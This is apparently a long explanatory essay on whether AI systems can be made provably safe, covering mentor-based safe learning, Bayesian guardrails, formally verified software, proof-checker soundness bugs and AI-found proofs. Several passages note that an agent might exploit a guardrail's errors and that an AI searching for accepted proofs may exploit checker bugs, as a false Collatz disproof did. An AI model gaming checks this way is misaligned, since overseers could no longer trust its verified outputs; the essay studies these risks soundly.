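### Recognising unfamiliar situations

A small risk at each step can add up to near-certain disaster. With a 0.1% risk in each round, an agent has less than a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. They assume "local generalization", which means that a mentor's action in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.

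This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Asking about one section gives the agent no information about the others. With enough sections, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds never asks about most of them, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but in the worst case the total chance of catastrophe approaches 100%, even with a mentor who is certain to avoid it.

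The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn. It uses a standard learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, but asks for help if it has not seen the mentor take the predicted action in a similar situation. The learning algorithm keeps wrong actions rare, and asking for help limits the risk from each one. The agent uses a stricter standard of similarity when there are more rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero.

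*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then acts separately. If only the agent falls into a trap, the comparison counts the loss at every later step. The average loss per step still falls towards zero.

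Over T rounds, the agent asks for help in a share of rounds roughly proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions along which situations vary. This share falls much more slowly when n is large. Ignoring constant factors, an agent with a million rounds asks in about 3% of them if n is 1, but in 53% if n is 10. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

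### Prior knowledge instead of a mentor

An agent may not need a mentor if it starts with enough knowledge. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent starts with a policy known to be safe and returns to it when exploring further might break a safety constraint. The paper proves that the agent can satisfy the constraint while its average regret falls towards zero. The designers must supply the safe policy. In the robot example, they would have to tell the robot about a safe button.

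Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a separate guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those that are too dangerous. It assigns probabilities to many theories of how the world works and updates those probabilities as data come in. Suppose five theories are equally plausible, and an action's risk of harm is 1% under four of them and 30% under the fifth. The average is just under 7%, which is far too low if the fifth theory is true. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory.

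If the data are independent draws from a fixed source, this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk, though the theorem gives no bound on how much data that takes. A second theorem drops the assumption of independent data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action at any time. This requires it to count a theory as plausible whenever the theory's probability is at least a tiny share, α, of the combined probability of that theory and all the more likely ones. The share α must be less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, so that initial probability cannot be zero.

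Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on an agent with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. Any reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion, so the most rewarding actions tended to be the most dangerous. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so 99% confidence required α to be below about 0.00001. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. Even if the risk of each action is limited, the total risk can be high. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions with a 10% risk each give about a 93% chance of an explosion.

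In practice, the guardrail would have to approximate these probabilities with a trained network, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The initial probabilities also matter. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a choice between options, one of which could be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents that started out wrongly believing the world was mostly safe kept choosing the trap. Agents that planned for the worst case across a range of probabilities avoided this, but had much higher regret when only 1% of worlds were risky.

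The table shows what the main theorems bound. None is a guarantee that the agent will never cause harm.

| Theorem | What it bounds | Can the bound reach zero? | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Regret against the best policy | Only in the limit, as the agent plans further ahead | A shrinking share of decisions |
| Cohen and Hutter | Probability of being the first to cause a given disaster | No, but it can be as low as desired | Probability falls to zero over time |
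| Plaut and colleagues, on avoiding catastrophe | Extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor | Only in the limit, with more rounds | A shrinking share of rounds |
| Plaut and colleagues, on irreversible dynamics | Average reward lost per step compared with the mentor | Only in the limit, with more rounds | A shrinking share of rounds |
| Bengio and colleagues | Risk of harm from each action | Yes, if all plausible theories call the action harmless, but the true theory may not be among them | None |

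### Agents with no teacher and no knowledge of the dangers

An agent with no mentor and no knowledge of the dangers is like the robot with two buttons. It can't be certain of avoiding a fatal action unless it has an option it knows is safe, such as doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study agents that have no mentor but can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar. How well they do depends partly on how often they meet situations very different from those they know. An agent that keeps declining may stay safe, but it has low coverage. Declining to act can also be dangerous, as it was for the car in the first section.

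Few real agents would be this ignorant. Kosoy points out that people already have the knowledge needed for any task a person can do, so the difficulty is passing it on. Some dangers also come with a warning. Plaut and colleagues mention that someone who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful about food afterwards, though their theorems don't cover this kind of learning. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children, whose parents try to make sure they can break an arm but not a neck.

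General competence, however, includes new tasks whose dangers nobody knows yet. If an agent must act in such a task and nothing distinguishes the safe actions from the fatal ones, nobody can certify in advance that it will survive, which is claim (c). Claim (b), that errors have a positive probability in use, holds on average over the possible worlds but may be false in the actual one. For example, a robot that always presses the blue button will never make an error if that button is safe.

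## The record of formally verified software

Despite Rice's theorem, researchers have proved particular operating systems, compilers and cryptographic programs correct. Others have then searched these programs for errors, and their findings are the best evidence of how much a guarantee protects against errors in practice.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Suppose a program adds up a list of numbers by starting with a total of 0 and adding one number at a time. The specification is that the final total equals the sum of the list. To prove that the program meets it, we show that the total always equals the sum of the numbers added so far. This is true at the start, and if it is true at any point, it is still true after the program adds the next number. So it is true at the end, however long the list is. A statement that stays true throughout a program's run is called an invariant.

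Proofs about real programs are too long and repetitive for people to check reliably, so researchers use proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A person or an AI system writes the proof in the assistant's language, and a small part of the assistant, the proof checker, tests whether each step follows the rules of logic. If the checker works correctly, any proof it accepts is valid, no matter who wrote it.

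The trusted base is everything a proof takes for granted. The developers of mlkem-native, a cryptographic library, list three ways a verified system can still go wrong. The specification may not capture what people want, as when a user of the adding program wanted an average. The mathematical model may not match the real system. For example, a proof might treat numbers as unlimited when the computer stores them in 32 bits, so a total above about 4.3 billion wraps round to a small number. The proof itself may also be untrustworthy, perhaps because a bug in the checker let an invalid step through.

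### seL4 and CompCert

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what they believed to be the first full correctness proof of a general-purpose operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, written in Isabelle, shows that the C code always behaves as an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never enters an infinite loop and can't be subverted by malformed requests.

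Student projects and porting the kernel to another type of processor had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or forgotten updates, but many could have crashed the kernel or created security holes. In one case, the hardware reported 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one line of code tested for 0. An earlier stage of the proof, which checked the design rather than the C code, had led to about 500 changes, about half of them related to bugs.

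The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each line of C. To make verification easier, the designers ran the kernel on one processor with interrupts mostly disabled, and left device drivers and decisions about memory to programs outside the kernel. Even so, one new feature that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

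seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave out. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the correct working of the hardware and its caches (small, fast stores of recently used data). The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct, but for some processors, automated tools now check the compiled code as well.

In July 2026, the developers announced a fix for a crash in this unproved part. According to the release notes for seL4 version 16 (2026), a program with enough authority could crash the whole system by asking the kernel to perform cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use. The fault affected all earlier versions on certain 32-bit Arm processors. Verified configurations were also affected, because the proof assumed that cache maintenance worked. The proof remained valid, but it did not show that the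 system could never crash.

The other landmark is CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France from the mid-2000s. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in one can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert comes with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source code requires, provided the program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert can also reject a program, which is a form of abstention.

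### Searching for errors in verified systems

In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point. CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover. After its developers fixed them, the researchers found no more wrong code in about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence for the value of the proof, because CompCert's optimisation stages were verified, and the same test had found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler.

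*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews CompCert's assumptions and its known bugs. None of the bugs were in the verified parts. Two were in the rules for interpreting source code, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. They came from ordinary mistakes, such as printing operands in the wrong order and failing to test every case.

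They also found false assumptions that had not yet caused any errors. The specification omitted some registers that certain instructions overwrite. CompCert kept nothing important in those registers, so its output was correct. But if someone had added a particular optimisation for two types of processor, CompCert would have produced wrong code and all its proofs would still have passed checking.

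In a 2017 paper, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data. They reviewed the code and tested the boundary between its verified and unverified parts. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the layer connecting the verified code to the operating system and the network, three in specifications and two in verification tools. One system, for example, relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but real networks sometimes do. Some bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols.

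A more recent target was lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved it correct early in 2026. One of its main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. (Two programs that simply returned their input would also satisfy that theorem, so it is not a complete specification of a compression program.)

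kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on it. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and asked a Claude agent to break it. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of altered inputs to software in the hope of making it fail. It also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks on zlib. In about 19 hours and 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory errors in the verified code but two bugs elsewhere.

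One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its data, and the program would run out of memory trying to reserve that much space. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. This is the same mismatch between mathematical and stored numbers as in the adding program.

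The absence of memory errors is weaker evidence than the total of 105 million suggests. Lean's design already prevents most such errors, even in programs without proofs. The agent's tools also checked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and a program can give a wrong answer without either.

### Errors in the proof checker

A bug in a proof checker could in principle cast doubt on every proof the checker has accepted. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prompted by a bug in Lean, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too.

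The Lean bug came to light on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

The release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.32.2 confirm that the bug could have made Lean accept a proof of any statement. When the checker processed a certain kind of nested definition, it dropped some of the definition's parameters without checking them, so invalid content in those parameters would go undetected. skybrian quotes the Lean team's fuller account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug because an earlier stage checks the same parameters, so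 someone had to send the definition directly to the checker. The team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a minimal example.

Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the parameters that Lean skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. *Lean4Lean* (2026) describes another checker, written in Lean, but that checker shared Lean's bug because its developers had copied that part of Lean's design.

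Researchers found several more faults over the same summer. The release notes for Lean (2026) version 4.34.0 describe three that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported after finding them with the company's internal models. Those for Lean (2026) version 4.32.1 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes another fault, a mismatch between Lean's mathematical definition of a text operation and the compiled code for it. If a program asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. A proof could use the first result to show that the piece was empty and the second to show that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's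 Last Theorem in a few lines. The trick works only if the proof relies on running compiled code. Lean records that reliance as an extra axiom, which anyone can see by listing the axioms the proof depends on.

| Fault | What a false proof needed | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check, fixed 22 July | A malicious program running in the same process as the checker | Lean's recommended method of checking untrusted proofs |
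| Missing check, fixed 28 July | A definition sent directly to the checker | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Stored results that depended on the order of earlier questions, fixed in September | A specially crafted input | Nanoda |
| A skipped test, fixed in September | A specially crafted input | Probably Lean4Lean, but not nanoda |
| A counter that wrapped round, fixed in September | A computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory | A checker that does not use Lean's runtime |
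| Conflicting answers about text, fixed in September | A proof that relies on compiled code | Reading the list of axioms |

All six bugs could have let a false result through, but only if someone had built a proof to exploit them. An honest mathematician would be very unlikely to build one by accident. The risk is greater with an AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept, because a proof that exploits a bug may be easier to find than a real one. A second, independent checker helps because the search must then find a proof that passes both, but it helps less if the two share code or design, or if one is out of date.

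### A disputed specification

ML-KEM is a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The company Cryspen has implemented it in a library called libcrux, much of which it has formally verified. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported two errors in the ML-KEM specification that Cryspen was verifying the code against, and a false statement in one of the proofs.

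The first error concerned rounding. At one point, ML-KEM multiplies a number by 3,329, divides the result by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before it divides, then dropping the remainder. The specification should have added 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is half of 2ᵈ, but it added 1,664, the right number for the reverse operation. When d is 4, zero should stay zero, but the specification turned it into 1,664/16 = 104.

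Symbolic Software is right that the specification was wrong for every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, but it wrongly claims the same for 11, the other value it lists. When d is 11, the two formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs, and an input of zero correctly gives zero.

The specification's other error was to add two lists of numbers in different mathematical representations without first converting one of them. The proof's false statement was that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in a single bit.

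The code was right in all three places, so the specification errors produced no wrong output. They remained because nobody had run the relevant proofs. The build system accepted some parts without checking them, including one that it skipped by default because checking was slow. Complete proofs would have exposed the errors, because correct code can't be proved to match a specification that requires different output. Symbolic Software argues instead that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched a wrong specification.

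Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, gave the company's position in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of the library and said that its documentation specifies which parts are verified. He also described HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified code. In nine years of use, its developers twice found errors in its specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified code around it. The article predates Symbolic Software's response to it, so it doesn't address the ML-KEM errors.

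The two sides partly disagree about what counts as verified code. If the term covers only the program, Bhargavan's statement is consistent with all three findings. But Symbolic Software also found that Cryspen's documentation marked these parts as fully verified, and code whose proof nobody has checked is not guaranteed to be correct, even if it happens to be.

In *Verification Theatre* (2026), Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software extends the criticism to thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi finds the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography but judges that the two projects managed them very differently, for example in whether they routinely ran their proofs.

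### An older argument about proving programs correct

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about programs would never deserve the confidence people place in mathematics. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, and find mistakes along the way. De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and they expected the specifications of real systems to be as long and messy as the systems themselves.

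Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of program proofs, dismissed an early version of the article by De Millo and colleagues as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Much of its argument no longer applies, because nobody needs to read a proof that a reliable program has checked. A specification can also be much shorter than the code it describes, as with seL4, whose abstract specification was about a third of the size of its C code. But people still have to read the specification and trust the checker, and that trust depends on a social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues described. Researchers try to break Lean's checker, write independent versions of it and publish the faults they find.

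In 1985, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued that every program relies on a simplified model of the world. A proof of correctness compares the program with a specification based on such a model, so it cannot show that the model fits the world. In October 1960, for example, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack after its radar detected the rising Moon. If the specification had left out the Moon, proving that the program met it would not have prevented the false alarm.

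In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer went further and argued that program verification rests on a confusion. He said that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, so only observation can show how it will behave. Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that published his article, and critics replied that nobody who worked on verification had ever claimed to prove anything about physical machines.

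Fetzer was right about the logic, and the developers of seL4 now say much the same, warning that the proof's predictions no longer apply if a cosmic ray changes a bit of memory. Claim (c), that nobody can certify that a system never errs, is therefore true of every physical machine if certifying means ruling out all doubt. But it is just as true of a pocket calculator, so it gives no reason to think that general competence and infallibility conflict.

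Doubt about a proof's assumptions is different from an error rate. If engineers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that an assumption is false, they can't be more than 99.9% sure of the guarantee, but this doesn't mean the system will fail once in every 1,000 uses. If the assumptions are true, it will never fail in the ways the proof excludes. If one is false, it may fail constantly, or not at all if the situations that would trigger a failure never arise.

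### Proofs written by AI

In 2008, the mathematician Thomas Hales gave a week of work as the standard time needed to turn one page of a mathematics textbook into a machine-checked proof. AI has greatly reduced that time. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, notes in the talk slides *Lean* (2026) that experts had not expected AI to be able to produce something like lean-zip yet. The AI that wrote it was a general-purpose system with no special training in proving theorems.

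In 2025, researchers released Verina, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model they tested wrote sound and complete specifications for about half of the tasks, but with one attempt per task, it proved fewer than 5% of programs correct. In another 2025 benchmark, models received the specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 27% of the tasks in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language that automates more of the proof.

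By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had written most of a proof about an entire operating-system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a Unix-based teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel, and took 102 days, including the time spent developing a new reasoning framework. The two researchers planned the proof and helped design its intermediate specifications, and their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They didn't have to inspect the proofs, because Rocq checks them.

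Xv6 was in some ways harder to verify than seL4, because it was not designed with verification in mind. It runs on several processors at once, can interrupt its own code partway through a task, and includes a file system. The proof applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. It covers eight processors taking turns in any order and power failures at any moment. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it, and one in the official model of the processor, which the proof relied on.

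The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem also covers several other commands, including ones that save files and read them after a restart. It does not require any output, so a system that never printed anything would satisfy it, just as a system that never answers a question makes no errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond, but this is a test, not a proof. They have not yet proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot spy on another.

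### Size, purpose and cost

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that guaranteeing the absence of bugs becomes possible with "truly small kernels". That was a reasonable view, since their 8,700-line kernel had taken 20 person-years. If both xv6 researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent less than seven person-months on a kernel about three-quarters of the size. That is more than 25 times as many lines per person-year, though they also had 17 more years of research and tools to build on. The gap would be smaller if the comparison used the six person-years that Klein and colleagues thought a second kernel would take.

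The work of verification can also grow faster than the program. In seL4, every operation has to preserve every invariant, so doubling both would quadruple the number of combinations to check. Developers can limit this by dividing a program into parts that barely affect each other, as in HACL*, where each algorithm has its own specification. Proof length is less of an obstacle than it was. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Still, xv6 is smaller than seL4, and nobody has produced a comparable proof for a system like Linux, which has tens of millions of lines. The evidence suggests that verified programs have been small because verification took so much work, but that evidence comes from small systems.

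Narrow purpose is harder to rule out as a reason for the successes. In one sense these programs are not narrow, since a kernel must cope with any program that people run on it and CompCert accepts an unlimited number of C programs. But people could write down precisely what seL4, CompCert and ML-KEM should each do. Their designers also knew why the code worked, which helped them find the invariants. Nobody has that kind of explanation for most of what a large neural network does.

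AI can now do much of the work of finding proofs, and it can help draft specifications. But people still have to decide whether a specification describes what they want, and several errors in verified systems came from specifications that didn't. For a task such as summarising a report well, nobody has a complete specification against which to prove a system correct, however easy proofs become to find.

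## General systems whose outputs pass through a proven checker

Rocq let Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on AI-written proofs without reading them, and a general system can work the same way. A fallible program proposes answers, and a small, trusted checker releases only those it can verify. If the checker is sound, every released answer is correct, however often the proposer is wrong. If no answer passes, the system abstains.

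This design is the strongest reason to doubt Turing's remark, because the proposer can be as intelligent and as fallible as its designers like. Nobody has to understand how the proposer works or know its error rate. The design is useful whenever checking an answer is easier than finding one. It takes some effort, for example, to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 × 97 is right. Mathematical proofs are similar. Langley (2026) argues in *We have proof automation now* that once a statement is correct, all that really matters about its proof is that it exists.

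### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Mathematicians use the inputs at which the function equals zero to estimate how often prime numbers occur. The hypothesis states that all of these inputs, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of 1/2.

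Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof in Lean instead of publishing a traditional paper. The proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, far more than any referee could read. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The certification rested on four checks.

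| What had to be true | How the communities established it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement means the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The files compile | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same exported proof |
| The theorem proved is exactly that statement | Two independent programs compared them |
| Every step is valid | Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof |

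Programs did most of this work, but a person had to do the first check, which was whether the Lean statement matches the Riemann Hypothesis. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the one-line statement in full: for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, s is not −2(n + 1) for any whole number n from 0 upwards, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires a function to have some value everywhere. Someone who knows both Lean and number theory has to judge whether such details are harmless.

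The statement also came before the proof. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

It is easy to get a formal statement wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to interpret such proofs, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be worse. If someone required n to be a multiple of 4, the statement would follow from a case that Fermat proved in the seventeenth century, and every proof checker would accept the proof.

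A proof may also be valid but prove something other than the intended result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the checker might have assumed so.

The Riemann hypothesis has a short formal statement because Mathlib already contained the definitions it needs. The statements of other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these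 definitions.

The checkers are less of a worry than they were in the summer of 2026, when researchers found several bugs in Lean's. One checker that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. Breitner (2026), who describes it in *Riemann con leche*, had only just created it. It checked 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Its guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the compiler and runtime used to build it could still have bugs.

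Two checkers gave inconclusive results at first, but neither had detected a mistake. Sutherland found that the version of con-leche shipped with Lean could not check the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it, so he had to use a newer version. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them when he raised the limit.

People knew that the proof was correct before they could explain it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a draft account for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November version was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Three days later, Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long, which six checkers accepted.

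So Turing's remark does not hold for a proposer paired with a checker in mathematics. The released proof has no errors if its small, well-tested trusted base is correct, and finding it took more mathematical ability than anyone had shown in 167 years of trying. Writing such proofs has also become much faster. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 26 times as long, in 11 days.

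### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a method that applies the same design to every problem with a fast checker. If we don't know which of two programs will solve a problem sooner, Marcus Hutter suggests in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, his short guide to the field, that we run them in parallel and stop when either finds an answer. This takes at most twice as long as the faster program would alone.

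Levin's search extends this to all possible programs. It gives a program that is l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time, as Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Most programs either never stop or print nonsense, so the search passes every output to the checker and releases the first correct one. If some program of length l finds a solution in time t, including the time for checking, the search finds one within time 2ˡ × t. The factor 2ˡ is constant because it depends on the program and not on the size of the problem.

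The search never releases a wrong answer, and it eventually solves every problem that any program can solve, provided a fast checker exists. But its running time includes an enormous constant factor. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that the search may be extremely slow even if the best program is only about 10 bytes long. Ten bytes is 80 bits, and 2⁸⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴, so if such a program needed one microsecond, the search could take 38 billion years.

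Dividing the time better is unlikely to solve this problem in general. For every solvable puzzle, there is a short, fast program with the solution written into it. If the slowdown grew only modestly (polynomially) with the length of the program, the search would solve every such puzzle almost as easily as this program prints the solution. Trevisan concludes that P would then equal NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. Most experts believe that P does not equal NP.

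Levin himself doubts that the constant has to be so large in practice. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), he argues that human brains must contain an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, because they evolved for jumping in trees yet can prove difficult theorems. In his search, each wasted bit in a program's description doubles the time. He asks whether there is a search algorithm that no other could beat by a factor of ten, even on selected problems, but leaves the question open.

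A trained model can reduce the constant by guessing better. If it proposes the right 80-bit program once in every 1,000 attempts, the system needs about 1,000 attempts on average instead of 10²⁴. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a language model that has to get a program through four stages of verification. It proves that if each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, the expected number of attempts is 4/δ, or 20 when δ is 0.2. In more than 90,000 simulated runs, the program always passed eventually. But the simulations assumed the same fixed chance of success as the theorem, so they provide little evidence about real models, which may have no chance of solving a hard problem.

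Levin's search never stops if the problem has no solution, so a practical version needs a time limit. It also requires a fast test of each answer. Hutter's method instead looks for a proof that a program solves the problem. It eventually runs only about five times slower than the fastest program that has such a proof and an easily computed limit on its running time. Before that, it may have to search through a huge number of proofs. If the shortest suitable proof is 100 characters long, his bound on this initial search exceeds 10²⁴⁰ steps. Hutter also says his theorem does not help at all with "poorly specified problems".

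### World models and safety specifications

Williams wonders whether an AI system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if it planned weddings well, no checker could prove that a plan was good. A program can verify that the plan stays within budget and seats every guest, but not that the guests will enjoy themselves or that it won't rain.

Some researchers have nevertheless proposed using proofs to control AI systems that act in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this was the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They mainly argued that even an untrusted and highly intelligent system could supply the proofs, because people can check them. They also hoped AI would extract the methods neural networks learn and rewrite them as ordinary code, which is easier to verify. Nobody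 has yet turned a large language model into readable code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, sets out a framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative assurance that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

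Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a reservoir with an area of one square kilometre. The safety specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres, and it now stands at 9 metres. The world model's only assumption is that at most 50 cubic metres of water flow in each second, enough to raise the level by 18 centimetres an hour. If the AI proposes to keep the gates closed for five hours, the verifier calculates that the level can't exceed 9.9 metres and approves the plan. It rejects a plan to keep them closed for six hours, because the level could reach 10.08 metres.

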